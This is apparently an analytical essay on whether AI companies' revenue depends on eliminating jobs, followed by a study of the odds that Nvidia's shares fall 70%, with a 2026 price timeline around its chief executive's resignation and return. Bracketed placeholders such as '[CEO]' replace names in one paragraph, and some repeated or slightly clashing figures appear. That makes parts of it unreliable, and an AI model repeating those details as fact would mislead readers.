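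Companies will also buy only so much advertising. They spend a little over $1 trillion a year on it worldwide, so AI could bring in another $1 trillion from advertising only if that market almost doubled. Much of OpenAI's advertising revenue will probably be taken from Google, which would not raise the combined revenue of the ten companies on Galloway's list.

Consumer subscriptions have a similar limit. At $20 a month, 100 million subscribers would pay $24 billion a year, a very good business for any one lab. Reaching $1 trillion a year would take more than 4 billion subscribers. Serving consumers is also expensive. Fitzgerald quotes Meta as calling its Muse AI "very compute-intensive to run", though the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

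New products could bring in far more, and Bain's calculation relies on them. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that productivity gains in existing businesses won't cover this spending. However, some of the products Bain has in mind would also replace workers. A driverless taxi is a new product for the company that runs it, but it takes fares from human drivers. A drug discovered with AI, or a computer game that could not otherwise exist, is a better example of revenue that doesn't eliminate jobs.

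Counting sales outside the United States is the largest correction to Galloway's figures. Microsoft earns about half of its revenue abroad. If the AI industry does the same, American employers would have to supply only half of the savings, which would reduce the job losses expected in the United States. Workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year, so $3 trillion is about 5% of their pay, compared with 23% of American wages. Foreign sales would spread the job losses across more countries without preventing them, and replacing a worker in a poor country saves less money.

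### More work from the same staff

Companies can also use AI to produce more without cutting jobs. A software company whose programmers become 30% faster may write 30% more software. The company will still pay for AI because it gains extra sales, even though it doesn't save on wages.

Avoiding mass job losses depends on how much more people want to buy. If employers could do today's work with 23% less labor, as in the $3 trillion case, keeping everyone employed would require output to rise by 30%. Spread over five years, that would add more than 5 percentage points a year to economic growth. Over ten years it would add about 2.7 points a year, still more than the usual American productivity growth of about 2%. A rich country could absorb that much extra output over a decade only if demand kept up in the industries where AI helps most.

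Automating part of a job sometimes leads to more people doing it. After American banks installed cash machines, each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number of tellers kept rising for decades. It fell later, when customers began banking online and needed fewer branches.

The way AI companies charge gives some idea of whether they are counting on mass job losses. Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant by the seat, usually one for each employee. The number of Copilot users increased by 50% in a quarter, according to Wheatley, and Microsoft would lose some Copilot revenue if its customers laid off employees who have seats. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from metered use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so it gets paid for work done by software whether or not a person is involved.

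Metered use of AI is growing very quickly. 鲍 (2026), in *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*, reports from Amazon's call with investors that Fortune 500 companies are spending nearly seven times as much as a year ago on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon rents out AI models. The amount of text and other data that Bedrock processes rose almost 17-fold. The two figures cover different groups of customers, but they suggest that the price of a given amount of AI work has fallen by more than half. Customers are buying far more of this work than before, and people are unlikely to have done most of it previously.

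None of these corrections rescues the industry alone, but they multiply. Let a be the share of revenue earned in the US, b the share that depends on saving labor, c the share of those savings that employers take by cutting jobs, and w the average pay of a lost job. Then:

jobs lost = (R × a × b × c) ÷ (s × w)

Suppose AI revenue reaches $1 trillion, half of it is American, and 80% of the American half depends on saving labor. If sellers capture a third of the savings, half of the savings come from job cuts, and the average job pays $100,000, the US would lose 6 million jobs. That is within the range of 5 to 7 million that Galloway gave in June. He seems to have reached his range without any of these steps, so it may well be right even though his reasoning is wrong.

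Six million jobs is about 4% of US payrolls. Losing them within a year would mean a severe recession. Spread over five years, the losses would average 100,000 a month, in an economy where about 3 million people quit their jobs each month. Employers could make many of these cuts by not replacing people who leave. So at $1 trillion of revenue, AI could avoid both of Galloway's outcomes. Under the same assumptions, Bain's $6 trillion would eliminate 36 million jobs, too many for it to avoid both.

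### Accepting the job losses and the share prices

When it launched in 2025, Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, made the case for accepting the choice Galloway poses and betting on the outcome he rejects. Its founders pointed out that American workers earn about $18 trillion a year (a wider measure than the wage bill used above) and workers worldwide about $60 trillion. On this view, the estimates from Bain and Columbia are large only compared with today's software market. A company selling automated labor could compete for all the world's pay, so a few trillion dollars of data centers would be a modest investment.

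Dario Amodei's forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years, which Galloway quoted, gives a less extreme case. Unemployment is now 4%, so roughly 10 to 27 million more people in the US would be out of work. At $100,000 each, employers would save $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion, and AI sellers who captured a third of that would collect between $350 billion and $900 billion. Sales abroad might double that revenue. Job losses on the scale Amodei expects could therefore justify Galloway's $1 trillion, but hardly Bain's $6 trillion.

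The weak point is again s, which competition could push down. Unemployment on that scale would also reduce what households can buy, and governments would face great pressure to tax or restrict AI. An investor who expects mass job losses has to believe that none of this will take the profits away. Nvidia is probably the best placed AI company here, because competing labs all need chips, but only while chips stay scarce.

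### What payrolls and surveys show so far

If AI has to replace workers to earn money, it should already have eliminated some jobs. The two labs' $118 billion a year would correspond to about $350 billion in saved wages if the labs received a third of the savings. If half of those wages were American, that would be about 1.8 million jobs, or 50,000 a month over three years. That loss would be too small to detect in the monthly payroll figures, which have a margin of error of more than 100,000. Economists therefore compare workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

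*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment in them by age. It used records for millions of workers up to July 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 13% relative to the least exposed. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

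The study compares workers within the same company at the same time, so a bad year for the company can't explain the gap. The result also held when the researchers left out technology companies, which may have hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. This is good evidence that AI has reduced hiring of beginners, but the number of people affected is small. If a fifth of the roughly 12 million employed Americans in this age group work in the most exposed occupations, 13% of them is about 300,000 people, and some of those will have found other work.

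Danish evidence points the other way. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time. Their pay and hours did not change measurably, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 1%. But the records ended in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions. Companies now use AI agents that can complete whole tasks, so the study is better evidence that the effect began slowly than that it will stay small.

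Executives also report little effect so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

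If American firms are typical, a 0.7% cut would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs, well below Galloway's figure. But the forecast productivity gain of 1.4% would save only about $180 billion on the US wage bill, and a third of that is $60 billion. Customers who expect to save so little won't pay $1 trillion for AI. Either the executives underestimated AI, which is quite possible given how much it has improved since they answered, or the industry's revenue will fall far short of its plans. This is the best evidence for Galloway's view that AI will produce neither the predicted job losses nor the predicted revenue.

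### AI and the weak labor market of late 2026

American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. The jobs report, released the same day as the news about OpenAI, could be read as a sign that Galloway's "labor chaos" has begun.

There are plainer explanations. AP's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes high inflation, the prospect of another rise in interest rates, and fuel prices pushed up by the war with Iran. All of these discourage hiring, even for work AI can't do. One month is also very little evidence. According to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), employers had added 165,000 jobs in October, so the two-month average was about 80,000.

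The unemployment rate doesn't fit a wave of layoffs either. It fell from 4.1% to 4.0%, about 6 points below where Galloway's 10 million lost jobs would put it. Unemployment can fall while employers cut jobs if people stop looking for work, or because the unemployment rate and the job count come from different surveys. Hourly wages were 3.0% higher than a year earlier, while consumers expected prices to rise 3.5% over the next year. Weak wage growth might mean that workers fear competition from AI, but wages also tend to grow slowly when employers everywhere are hiring less.

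If AI were cutting jobs, employment would fall in the occupations exposed to it but hold up elsewhere in the same companies, and those companies' output would keep growing. Rising interest rates instead hit construction and other businesses that depend on borrowing, and usually reduce output along with jobs. Researchers can't separate the two effects with the November totals, but they can with payroll records like ADP's if they extend them through 2026. A recession would make that comparison harder, because companies often wait for a bad year to make cuts that new technology has already made possible.

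## What a 70% fall would take, and how often such falls happen

If AI revenue falls short of what the industry needs, Nvidia's shares will probably suffer, but 70% is a very large fall even for bad news. Its size depends on two numbers, because a share price always equals earnings per share multiplied by the price-earnings ratio:

share price = earnings per share × price-earnings ratio

By definition, a share's price equals earnings per share times the price-to-earnings ratio. This separates losses caused by lower profits from losses caused by investors paying less for each dollar of profit. For the price to fall 70%, the remaining fraction of earnings times the remaining fraction of the ratio must equal 0.3. If earnings halve, the ratio has to fall by 40%, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If both fall by the same proportion, each has to fall by about 45%.

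The ratio falls when investors expect slower growth. It also tends to fall when interest rates rise, because profits far in the future are then worth less today. Haver Analytics' *Observations about Economic Performance and Stock Market Valuations* (2026) gives an example from the mid-1960s, when the ten largest American stocks traded at an average of 42 times profit. Valuations weakened as inflation rose from 1.5% in 1965 to 5.8% in 1970 and the Federal Reserve more than doubled interest rates, then collapsed in the early 1970s. Nvidia's ratio could likewise fall for reasons that have little to do with AI.

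### March and December compared

The table gives the price-earnings ratio at which Nvidia's stock would be down 70%, depending on what happens to profit. The March column starts from the $4.90 a share that Nvidia had earned over the previous year. The other two columns start from $10.80 a share, four times the $2.70 it earned in the October quarter.

| Change in profit per share | From $178 in March to $53 | From October's record $241 to $72 | From $137 on December 4 to $41 |
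|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Down 25% | 14.5 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Down 50% | 21.8 | 13.4 | 7.6 |
| Down 70% | 36 | 22 | 12.7 |

In March, Nvidia's shares could have fallen 70% without any fall in profit if investors had become less optimistic and valued the company at 11 times its earnings. That ratio is low for a technology company but ordinary for a bank or a carmaker.

By December this kind of crash had become very hard to imagine. Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio was down to about 13 on annualised earnings, and a further 70% fall with unchanged earnings would take it below 4. The company would be worth about $1 trillion while earning $261 billion a year, so a buyer would earn back the price in less than four years. Investors sell shares at such a low multiple of earnings only when they expect a slump, as they did with Micron in 2018.

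A further 70% fall would therefore require a collapse in profits, or at least a widespread belief that one was coming. Such a fall is also practically incompatible with Nvidia's own forecast. If profit reached the $15.91 a share that analysts expected for fiscal 2028, a price of $41 would be 2.6 times earnings.

A 70% fall measured from peak to trough would take less. On December 4 the shares were already 43% below their October record. If profit halved and investors still paid about 13 times earnings, the price would be about $68, or 72% below the record. A bad but familiar kind of chip slump could therefore be enough to complete the fall.

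Even that calculation may be too gloomy, because the ratio often rises when profits are temporarily low. At its low in October 2022, with profits falling fast, Nvidia still traded at about 37 times its past year's earnings. But investors then had good reason to expect profits to recover, and they would have less reason if the large cloud companies decided they had built too many data centers.

### How far sales would have to fall

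When Nvidia's sales fall, its profit falls faster, but the difference is smaller than at most companies because its operating expenses are so low relative to its gross profit. In the October quarter, it had about $86.6 billion left after the cost of making its products. It spent about $9 billion of that on operating expenses, leaving $77.5 billion of operating profit.

If Nvidia's gross margin stayed at 75%, sales would have to fall 45% to halve its operating profit and 63% to cut it by 70%. But a slump would probably lower prices too. If the gross margin dropped to 60%, a 31% fall in sales would halve operating profit, and a 53% fall would cut it by 70%. Any write-downs on Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments would reduce profit further.

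In fiscal 2023, Nvidia's profit fell 55% even though its revenue was flat at $27 billion, because its gross margin fell from 65% to 57% and its operating expenses rose by about half. This is unlikely to happen again, because operating expenses are now only about 8% of revenue, compared with 41% then. For profit to fall that much now, sales or prices would have to fall a long way.

### Industries that rose steeply

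The economist Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested his view on American industries. It found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry had risen at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. It counted a case as a crash if the industry then fell 40% or more from any point within the next two years.

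By this definition, 21 of the 40 industries crashed. The ordinary chance of such a crash in any two-year period was 14%, so a crash was almost four times as likely after a steep rise. After rises of 150% or more, 12 of 15 industries crashed. The pattern was much the same abroad, where 53 of 107 steep rises ended in a crash.

Fama was nevertheless right about average returns. Over the two years after a steep rise, the 40 industries returned 0% on average, about the same as the market. Some kept rising. Those that crashed gained another 30% on average before peaking, about six months after meeting the test. An investor who correctly identified a bubble and sold could therefore have seemed wrong for half a year, and anyone who had bet against the industry with borrowed money might have had to abandon the bet before prices fell.

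A 70% fall was much rarer than a crash as Greenwood and colleagues define it. Among the industries that crashed, the average fall was 60%, and only three of the 40 lost 70% or more:

- electronic equipment, which includes chipmakers, lost 75% after the dot-com boom;
- steel lost 75% after a rise that ended in 2008;
- coal lost 74%, also from 2008.

That is 7.5% of the cases. All three happened while the whole stock market was falling heavily, and two happened in the same financial crisis, so they hardly count as three independent events. Computer hardware came close, with a fall of 68%.

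These figures apply only loosely to Nvidia. Its steepest rise came in 2023 and 2024. By March 2026 its shares had roughly doubled in two years, but they had not beaten the market by 100 percentage points, so Nvidia alone would not have met the test. A single company is also riskier than an industry, where one firm may gain what another loses. By November 20, Nvidia had fallen about 47% from its October record, which would count as a crash under this definition.

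The study also weakens one of the optimists' arguments. Sales had grown about as fast in the American industries that crashed as in those that didn't, if anything slightly faster. Better warning signs were rising volatility, an accelerating share price, newer companies rising faster than older ones, and companies issuing many new shares. Nvidia is buying back its shares, but other AI companies are raising money, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus to sell shares. With only 40 cases, some of these signs may have worked by chance, although Greenwood and colleagues corrected for the number of signs they tested.

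### Individual shares

A 70% fall is common among individual companies' shares. In *Drawdowns and Recoveries* (2025), Mauboussin and Callahan measured the worst peak-to-trough fall of each of more than 6,500 American shares between 1985 and 2024, and found a median of 85%. Their counts imply that about 74% fell at least 70% at some point. The true proportion is probably higher, because they left out companies that went bankrupt or that exchanges delisted, whose shares often lose everything.

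However, this is a lifetime risk, covering up to 40 years for each company, and many of the companies were tiny, so it doesn't mean Nvidia has a 74% chance of falling 70% by June 2028. Shares whose worst fall was between 70% and 75% took two and a half years on average to reach the bottom, longer than the 24 months in Galloway's June forecast.

Even among the 20 shares with the best returns over the whole period, 12 fell at least 70% at some point, including Apple, which lost 83%. Only about 35% of the shares that lost 70% or more regained their old peak. Of those that lost between 70% and 75%, 62% regained it, in a little over three years on average, compared with 16% of those that lost 95% or more.

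Companies that were already among the largest in the world are a more useful comparison. Cisco, briefly the most valuable company in March 2000, was down 70% within about a year and 89% by October 2002. Microsoft, which Cisco had just overtaken, fell 65% in a year, and Intel fell 82% in just over two years. More recently, Meta and Tesla each lost more than 70% within 14 months, from a market value of about $1 trillion or more. So a company's size doesn't rule out such a fall, but these examples may make one seem more common than it is, because people choosing examples tend to remember the crashes.

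Splitting three of these falls into profit and ratio shows how they happened:

| | Fall in share price | Past year's profit per share | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 to October 2002 | 89% | Down about 30%, after a year of losses | From about 200 to 34 |
| Meta, September 2021 to November 2022 | 77% | Down 22% | From 28 to 8.5 |
| Tesla, November 2021 to January 2023 | 74% | Roughly tripled | From about 400 to 34 |

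In each case, a lower price-to-earnings ratio accounted for most or all of the fall in the share price. Tesla's share price fell by almost three-quarters while its profit per share tripled. When Cisco's share price was at its lowest, its ratio was still nearly the same as Nvidia's in March 2026. Amazon's fall after 2000 can't be split between profits and the ratio because the company had no profits.

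Meta is the closest precedent for a crash from Nvidia's March price. It was very profitable, and it started from 28 times earnings, compared with Nvidia's 36. Investors disliked its heavy spending on virtual reality and data centers, and they feared that its advertising business had stopped growing. They later regained confidence, and the shares passed their old peak in January 2024. None of the three precedents is much of a guide to a further 70% fall from Nvidia's December price, because Nvidia's ratio is no longer high, at 13 times earnings.

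### Nvidia's own large falls

Nvidia has fallen more than 70% twice since it went public in January 1999. The table shows five of its large falls, measured between closing prices. The profit figures compare the fiscal years nearest to each fall.

| Peak to low | Fall | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| January to October 2002 | 90% | Fell from $177 million to $91 million |
| October 2007 to November 2008 | 85% | Went from $798 million to a loss of $30 million |
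| October to December 2018 | 56% | Rose 36% to $4.1 billion, then fell 32% |
| November 2021 to October 2022 | 66% | Fell from $9.8 billion to $4.4 billion |
| January to April 2025 | 37% | Rose from $72.9 billion to $120 billion |

Each of the three largest falls came with a drop in profit of at least half, which is consistent with the arithmetic. The fall of 2002, which Mauboussin and Callahan describe in detail, took only nine months. An index of chipmakers fell 65% over the same period, so an industry-wide slump explains much of Nvidia's fall. Nvidia also had its own problems, including a Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry that led it to restate several years of accounts. The shares took until November 2006 to recover.

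Less than a year after that recovery, Nvidia's shares began their second-largest fall. A recession cut demand for computers, and the company had to pay for repairs to laptops with faulty chips.

In 2018 Nvidia's share price fell before its profit did. Demand from cryptocurrency miners had dried up, leaving shops with more Nvidia chips than they could sell. The price-to-earnings ratio fell from about 42 to 17 in 12 weeks, but profit over the past year was still rising when the shares reached their low. Profit dropped by a third the following year.

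In 2025, by contrast, the shares fell as investors worried first about a cheap Chinese AI model from DeepSeek and then about American tariffs. Profit kept growing, and the shares were back at a record within three months of the low.

Nvidia's stock has fallen at least 70% twice in nearly 28 years, or in about one two-year period in seven. That figure is very rough because it comes from only two events, and Nvidia was a different company then. It was worth less than $25 billion, sold mostly graphics chips for personal computers, made smaller profits, and depended less on a few very large buyers.

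### The odds in option prices

Option prices offer a different kind of estimate, because traders lose money when they are wrong. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, until a certain date. A put with a strike far below the current price pays off only after a crash, so its price reflects how likely traders think a crash is and how much they will pay to insure against one.

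The usual way to extract a probability is the Black-Scholes model. With S for today's share price, K for the strike, T for the time in years, r for the interest rate and v for volatility, the chance that the shares will end below K is N(−d2), where

d2 = [ln(S/K) + (r − v²/2) × T] ÷ (v × √T)

N(−d2) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below −d2. d2 is roughly how many standard deviations below its expected level the share would have to finish to reach the strike. In the formula for d2, the first term is the distance to the strike. The second is the share's expected drift, which volatility lowers, because a share that falls 50% and then rises 50% ends up 25% down. The divisor is the size of an ordinary price swing over the period.

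All of these numbers are known except v, so traders work backwards to find the value of v that makes the model's price match the option's actual price. This value is the option's implied volatility, the size of future price swings consistent with its price, stated as a yearly percentage.

For a 70% fall, K is 30% of S. In late July, according to Amberson (2026), in *The Options Are Charging for Nvidia's Earnings, Not Its Credit Scare*, the implied volatility of one-year Nvidia options was 42.4%. Using that figure for two years, with an interest rate of 4%, the calculation goes as follows:

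1. The distance is ln(1 ÷ 0.3), or 1.204.
2. The drift is (0.04 − 0.090) × 2, or about −0.100, which leaves 1.104.
3. An ordinary swing is 0.424 × √2, or 0.600.
4. So d2 is 1.104 ÷ 0.600, or 1.84, and N(−1.84) is 3.3%.

The next table repeats this calculation with volatilities from other dates in 2026. Its last column gives the chance that the shares would be down 70% at some point during the two years, even if they later recovered.

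| Date | Implied volatility | Chance of ending at least 70% down | Chance of touching that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | 34.4% (30-day) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| July 28 | 42.4% (one-year) | 3.3% | 6% |
| November 6 | 57.1% (30-day) | 12% | 21% |
| November 20 | 72.2% (30-day) | 23% | 38% |

The April figure, from AlphaQuery, is the closest to the Moody's podcast. The November figures come from Options Analysis Suite's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Volatility Skew* (2026) and *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) IV/HV History* (2026).

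Most of the variation between the rows comes from using 30-day volatility for a two-year question. A 30-day option reflects the next month's news, such as an earnings report or a missing chief executive. Traders don't expect such turbulence to last two years, and in November they were pricing later-dated options at lower volatilities. The 30-day figure can also change quickly. It rose from 52.7% on November 19 to 72.2% the next day. The one-year figure from July is therefore the best of the four for this purpose, but it predates the autumn's troubles, so the right number for early December is probably higher.

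Short-term volatility was still high at the start of that month. 中财网's *期权交易员预测英伟达本周股价波动8%* (2026) reported that options implied a move of about 8% in either direction that week, to around $136 or $158. That is equivalent to an annual volatility of roughly 58%. By December 4 the shares were near the bottom of that price range.

Amberson also tested whether option traders began to fear a collapse in July, when reports of Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI alarmed the bond market. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt had just risen by the most on record, and the shares had fallen 5%. Over two days, 30-day implied volatility rose 4.5 points, but three of those points came from the approaching earnings report. Puts that pay off only in a very large fall gained just 0.7 points, and one-year volatility fell slightly. Option traders evidently didn't take the guarantees as a sign of a coming crash. But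 Amberson notes that 30-day options and five-year debt insurance measure different risks.

### Why low strikes need their own volatility

The volatilities in the table come from options with strikes close to the share price. They understate the odds of a crash, because traders price options with low strikes at higher volatilities. On November 6, with the shares at $187.35, volatility was 57.1% for strikes near the share price, 76.4% for a January put with a strike of $100, and 96.9% for a December put with a strike of $80.

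The Black-Scholes model assumes that prices move smoothly and that volatility never changes. Real shares sometimes drop 15% overnight, and their volatility usually rises as they fall. Sellers of options that insure against a crash know this and charge more. Since v is the only number in the formula that can be adjusted to match the higher price, it comes out higher for those options.

With the 57.1% volatility, the chance that Nvidia would end below $100 on January 15 was 0.8%. With the put's own volatility of 76.4%, it was 4.2%, about five times as high. The second figure is somewhat too high because the simple formula ignores how quickly volatility changes from one strike to the next. Allowing for that lowers it to about 3%.

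Two weeks later, the shares were at $128.61, according to Options Analysis Suite, and the same put had risen from about $0.50 to $3.70. The formula then gave a 24% chance of the shares ending below $100, or about 20% after the same correction. A close at $100 would be 59% below the October record.

A similar adjustment would raise the two-year chance of ending at least 70% down from 3.3% to about 9%, if a two-year put with a strike price at 30% of the share price had an implied volatility ten points above July's one-year figure. The ten points are an assumption. The markup on the $100 put in November was nearly twice that, but the markup usually shrinks for options with longer to run.

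### Why these are not real-world odds

Odds taken from option prices tend to exaggerate the chance of a crash, even when they are calculated with the right volatility. Investors pay more for puts than they expect to collect, as people do for fire insurance. A put on Nvidia would pay off when many of its owner's other shares were probably falling too, which is when the owner would value the money most.

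Part of this premium can be seen by comparing implied volatility with how much the shares have actually moved. On November 6, implied volatility was 57.1%, while actual volatility over the previous 20 trading days was 48.8%. Implied volatility isn't always higher, and on November 18 it was lower. But over long periods, option sellers have usually earned a profit for taking the risk.

The formula also assumes that the shares will grow at the interest rate, here 4% a year, but most people who hold a risky share expect more. If Nvidia's expected return were 10% a year, the 3.3% chance would fall to 2.1%. Someone who thinks the shares are badly overpriced would assume a lower return and get a higher chance.

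The wording of the question can matter as much as any of this. A share is almost twice as likely to fall 70% at some point within two years as to be down more than 70% at the end, because a share that has just fallen that far has roughly an even chance of finishing the period higher. Meta spent only a few weeks more than 70% below its peak, and exactly two years after the peak its loss was much smaller.

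A 70% fall from a later peak is even more likely, because the shares can rise first. If Nvidia's shares gained 30% before crashing, as industries in the Greenwood study did on average, a 70% fall from the new peak would leave them only 61% below their starting price.

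## What happened to Nvidia's shares from March to December 2026

Nvidia's shares closed at about $178 on March 19, 2026, the date of the Moody's podcast. They rose by about a third to a record close of about $241 on October 6, then fell to about $139 by December 4, which was 22% below the March price and 42% below the record.

| Date | Closing price | Change from March 19 | Change from October 6 | Event |
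|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 19 | about $178 | – | – | Moody's podcast |
| March 30 | $165.17 | −7% | – | Spring low |
| May 14 | about $234 | +31% | – | First peak |
| July 8 | about $197 | +10% | – | About $1 trillion lost since May |
| October 6 | about $241 | +35% | – | Record |
| November 6 | about $187 | +5% | −22% | Last close before Huang's apology |
| November 11 | about $174 | −3% | −28% | Last close before Huang resigned |
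| November 12 | $166.19 | −7% | −31% | Huang resigns |
| November 20 | $125.53 | −30% | −48% | Autumn low |
| November 23 | $164.50 | −8% | −32% | Huang returns |
| December 3 | about $150 | −16% | −38% | Senate hearing |
| December 4 | about $139 | −22% | −42% | Nvidia delays its quarterly report |

The last price is an estimate. The shares were down just over 9% when they traded at $136.81 on December 4, and they ended the day down 7.8%, which implies a close of about $139. Both falls are about a percentage point larger if measured to $136.81.

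### From the March low to the October record

Selling on the day of the podcast looked right for less than two weeks. The shares reached their spring low on March 30, when investors were questioning the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's October article *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). The shares then rose by more than 40% in about six weeks.

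The summer fall had a different cause, which was that investors were moving their money to other chipmakers. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *The great wipeout* reported that Nvidia's shares had lost 16% since their May 14 peak, and the company about $1 trillion of market value. Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so the loss was closer to $900 billion. Micron's shares had more than tripled since January, because high prices for memory chips had lifted its gross margin to 84.9% from 39% a year earlier. Over the same months, an index of semiconductor companies had gained 74%, and Nvidia only 5.6%. These investors were betting that the AI boom would enrich more companies, which is almost the opposite of what Galloway expected.

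The shares bottomed at about $191 in late July, around the time of the first reports that Nvidia might guarantee OpenAI's obligations. 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026) attributes the recovery to Nvidia's forecast of 70% sales growth for fiscal 2028, when investors had expected 45%, and to its authorization of the extra $150 billion of share buybacks. On October 2 the shares passed their May record during trading, valuing Nvidia at about $5.7 trillion, according to 이데일리's *[美특징주]엔비디아, 장중 사상 최고가 경신…시총 5.7조달러 터치* (2026).

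The shares kept rising for two more trading days. 정 (2026), in *엔비디아, 3.8%만 더 오르면 시총 6조달러 돌파*, reported a close of $238.90 on October 5. The next day the price reached $243.37 during trading, valuing Nvidia at $5.86 trillion. Option prices on October 5 implied about a two-in-three chance of Nvidia reaching $6 trillion by December 18, but in early December it was worth about $3.3 trillion. Few of the traders behind those odds can have expected so large a shortfall, though one miss doesn't show that the odds were wrong.

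### The fall before Huang's apology

By November 6, the shares had lost 22%, or about $54 of the roughly $102 they would lose by December 4. Huang had not yet publicly confirmed anything about his conduct. The New York Times published the first report on October 29, according to the timeline in AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026).

That report came too late to explain all of the fall, and perhaps too late to explain most of it. On November 20, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026) cited a decline of more than 29% since the end of October, which implies that the shares ended October at roughly $190. So they had dropped about $50 by the second trading day after the report appeared. The scandal could account for that drop only if nearly all of it happened in those two days.

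Investors also had reason to worry about Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, whose latest results showed that all three had spent more cash than they took in. On one day in early November, the Nasdaq fell 3%, Nvidia more than 5% and Intel more than 8%, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

### Huang's resignation and return

Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that Huang apologized to employees for infidelity on November 8, and that Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation into whether his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, broke US law or company policy. According to the article, US officials accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

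News of a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive, followed on November 11. The shares fell about 8% in after-hours trading, and Huang resigned the next morning. On November 12 the shares fell as much as 14% at the open but closed down 4.3%, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reported. Tangermann (2026), in *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, thought many buyers saw a bargain because the business was still strong.

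That confidence lasted about a day. By November 20 the shares had fallen another 24%, even though on November 17 Nvidia had announced better results than analysts expected. On the earnings call, the new chair, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The worst day was probably November 20. EconoTimes reported the shares down 3.7% that morning, but they must have lost at least 7.8% by the close, because 每日经济新闻 calls the 7.8% fall on December 4 the largest since November 20.

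The board reinstated Huang on November 23. The shares rose 31% that day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). The rise added about $940 billion to Nvidia's market value and brought the price within $2 of its close on the day he resigned.

Accounts differ on why the board changed its mind. Nvidia said in its announcement that the vote was unanimous, that the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government", and that the investigation would continue. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reported that President Trump said he had convinced the board. Inquisitr cites an NBC News report that Trump and other senior officials pressured the directors, which Nvidia has not confirmed.

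A panel on the investment podcast *Halftime Report* debated whether AI shares now had a "presidential put", meaning that the government would step in to stop them falling too far. If investors believed this, some of the 31% gain in Nvidia's share price had little to do with Huang's skill as a manager.

On December 3, [CEO] testified to the Senate banking committee that he had had affairs with a senior [company] employee and with the former [second company] executive. His testimony settles the dispute over the two relationships, but the alleged link to Chinese intelligence remains an accusation. The shares closed at about $150 that day, having already lost more than a third of the gain from his return.

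### The delayed report and the material weakness

Nvidia had held back its full quarterly report, or 10-Q, on November 17, and the report was due on December 4. On December 1 Kress said she still expected it to be on time. During trading on December 4 the news site Semafor reported that it would probably be late, and after the market closed Nvidia confirmed that it would be, in a notice signed by Kress.

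The notice reports a material weakness in Nvidia's internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. A weakness is "material" if there is a reasonable possibility that the checks would miss a significant error in the accounts. A material weakness does not mean an error has occurred, and Nvidia says this one caused none in the results it has already published.

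Nvidia attributed the problem to its leaders, writing in the notice that "senior management failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*). Senior managers had also not reported their relationships, which company policy requires them to do. Companies have such rules because a manager who is close to someone at a customer or supplier may have a personal reason to approve a deal, and colleagues who don't know about the relationship won't think to check.

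The investigation has also grown and now covers possible breaches of export rules and a former executive vice president's relationship with a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro. The notice describes these as matters under review, not findings.

Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on two documents from its last annual report: the managers' assessment of the controls and a report on those controls by its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Duprey (2026) suggests in *Nvidia Just Missed an SEC Filing Deadline for the First Time* that this could matter more than any earnings figure. That seems too strong for now, because an auditor's report on controls is separate from its opinion on the accounts, and Nvidia has not withdrawn the accounts.

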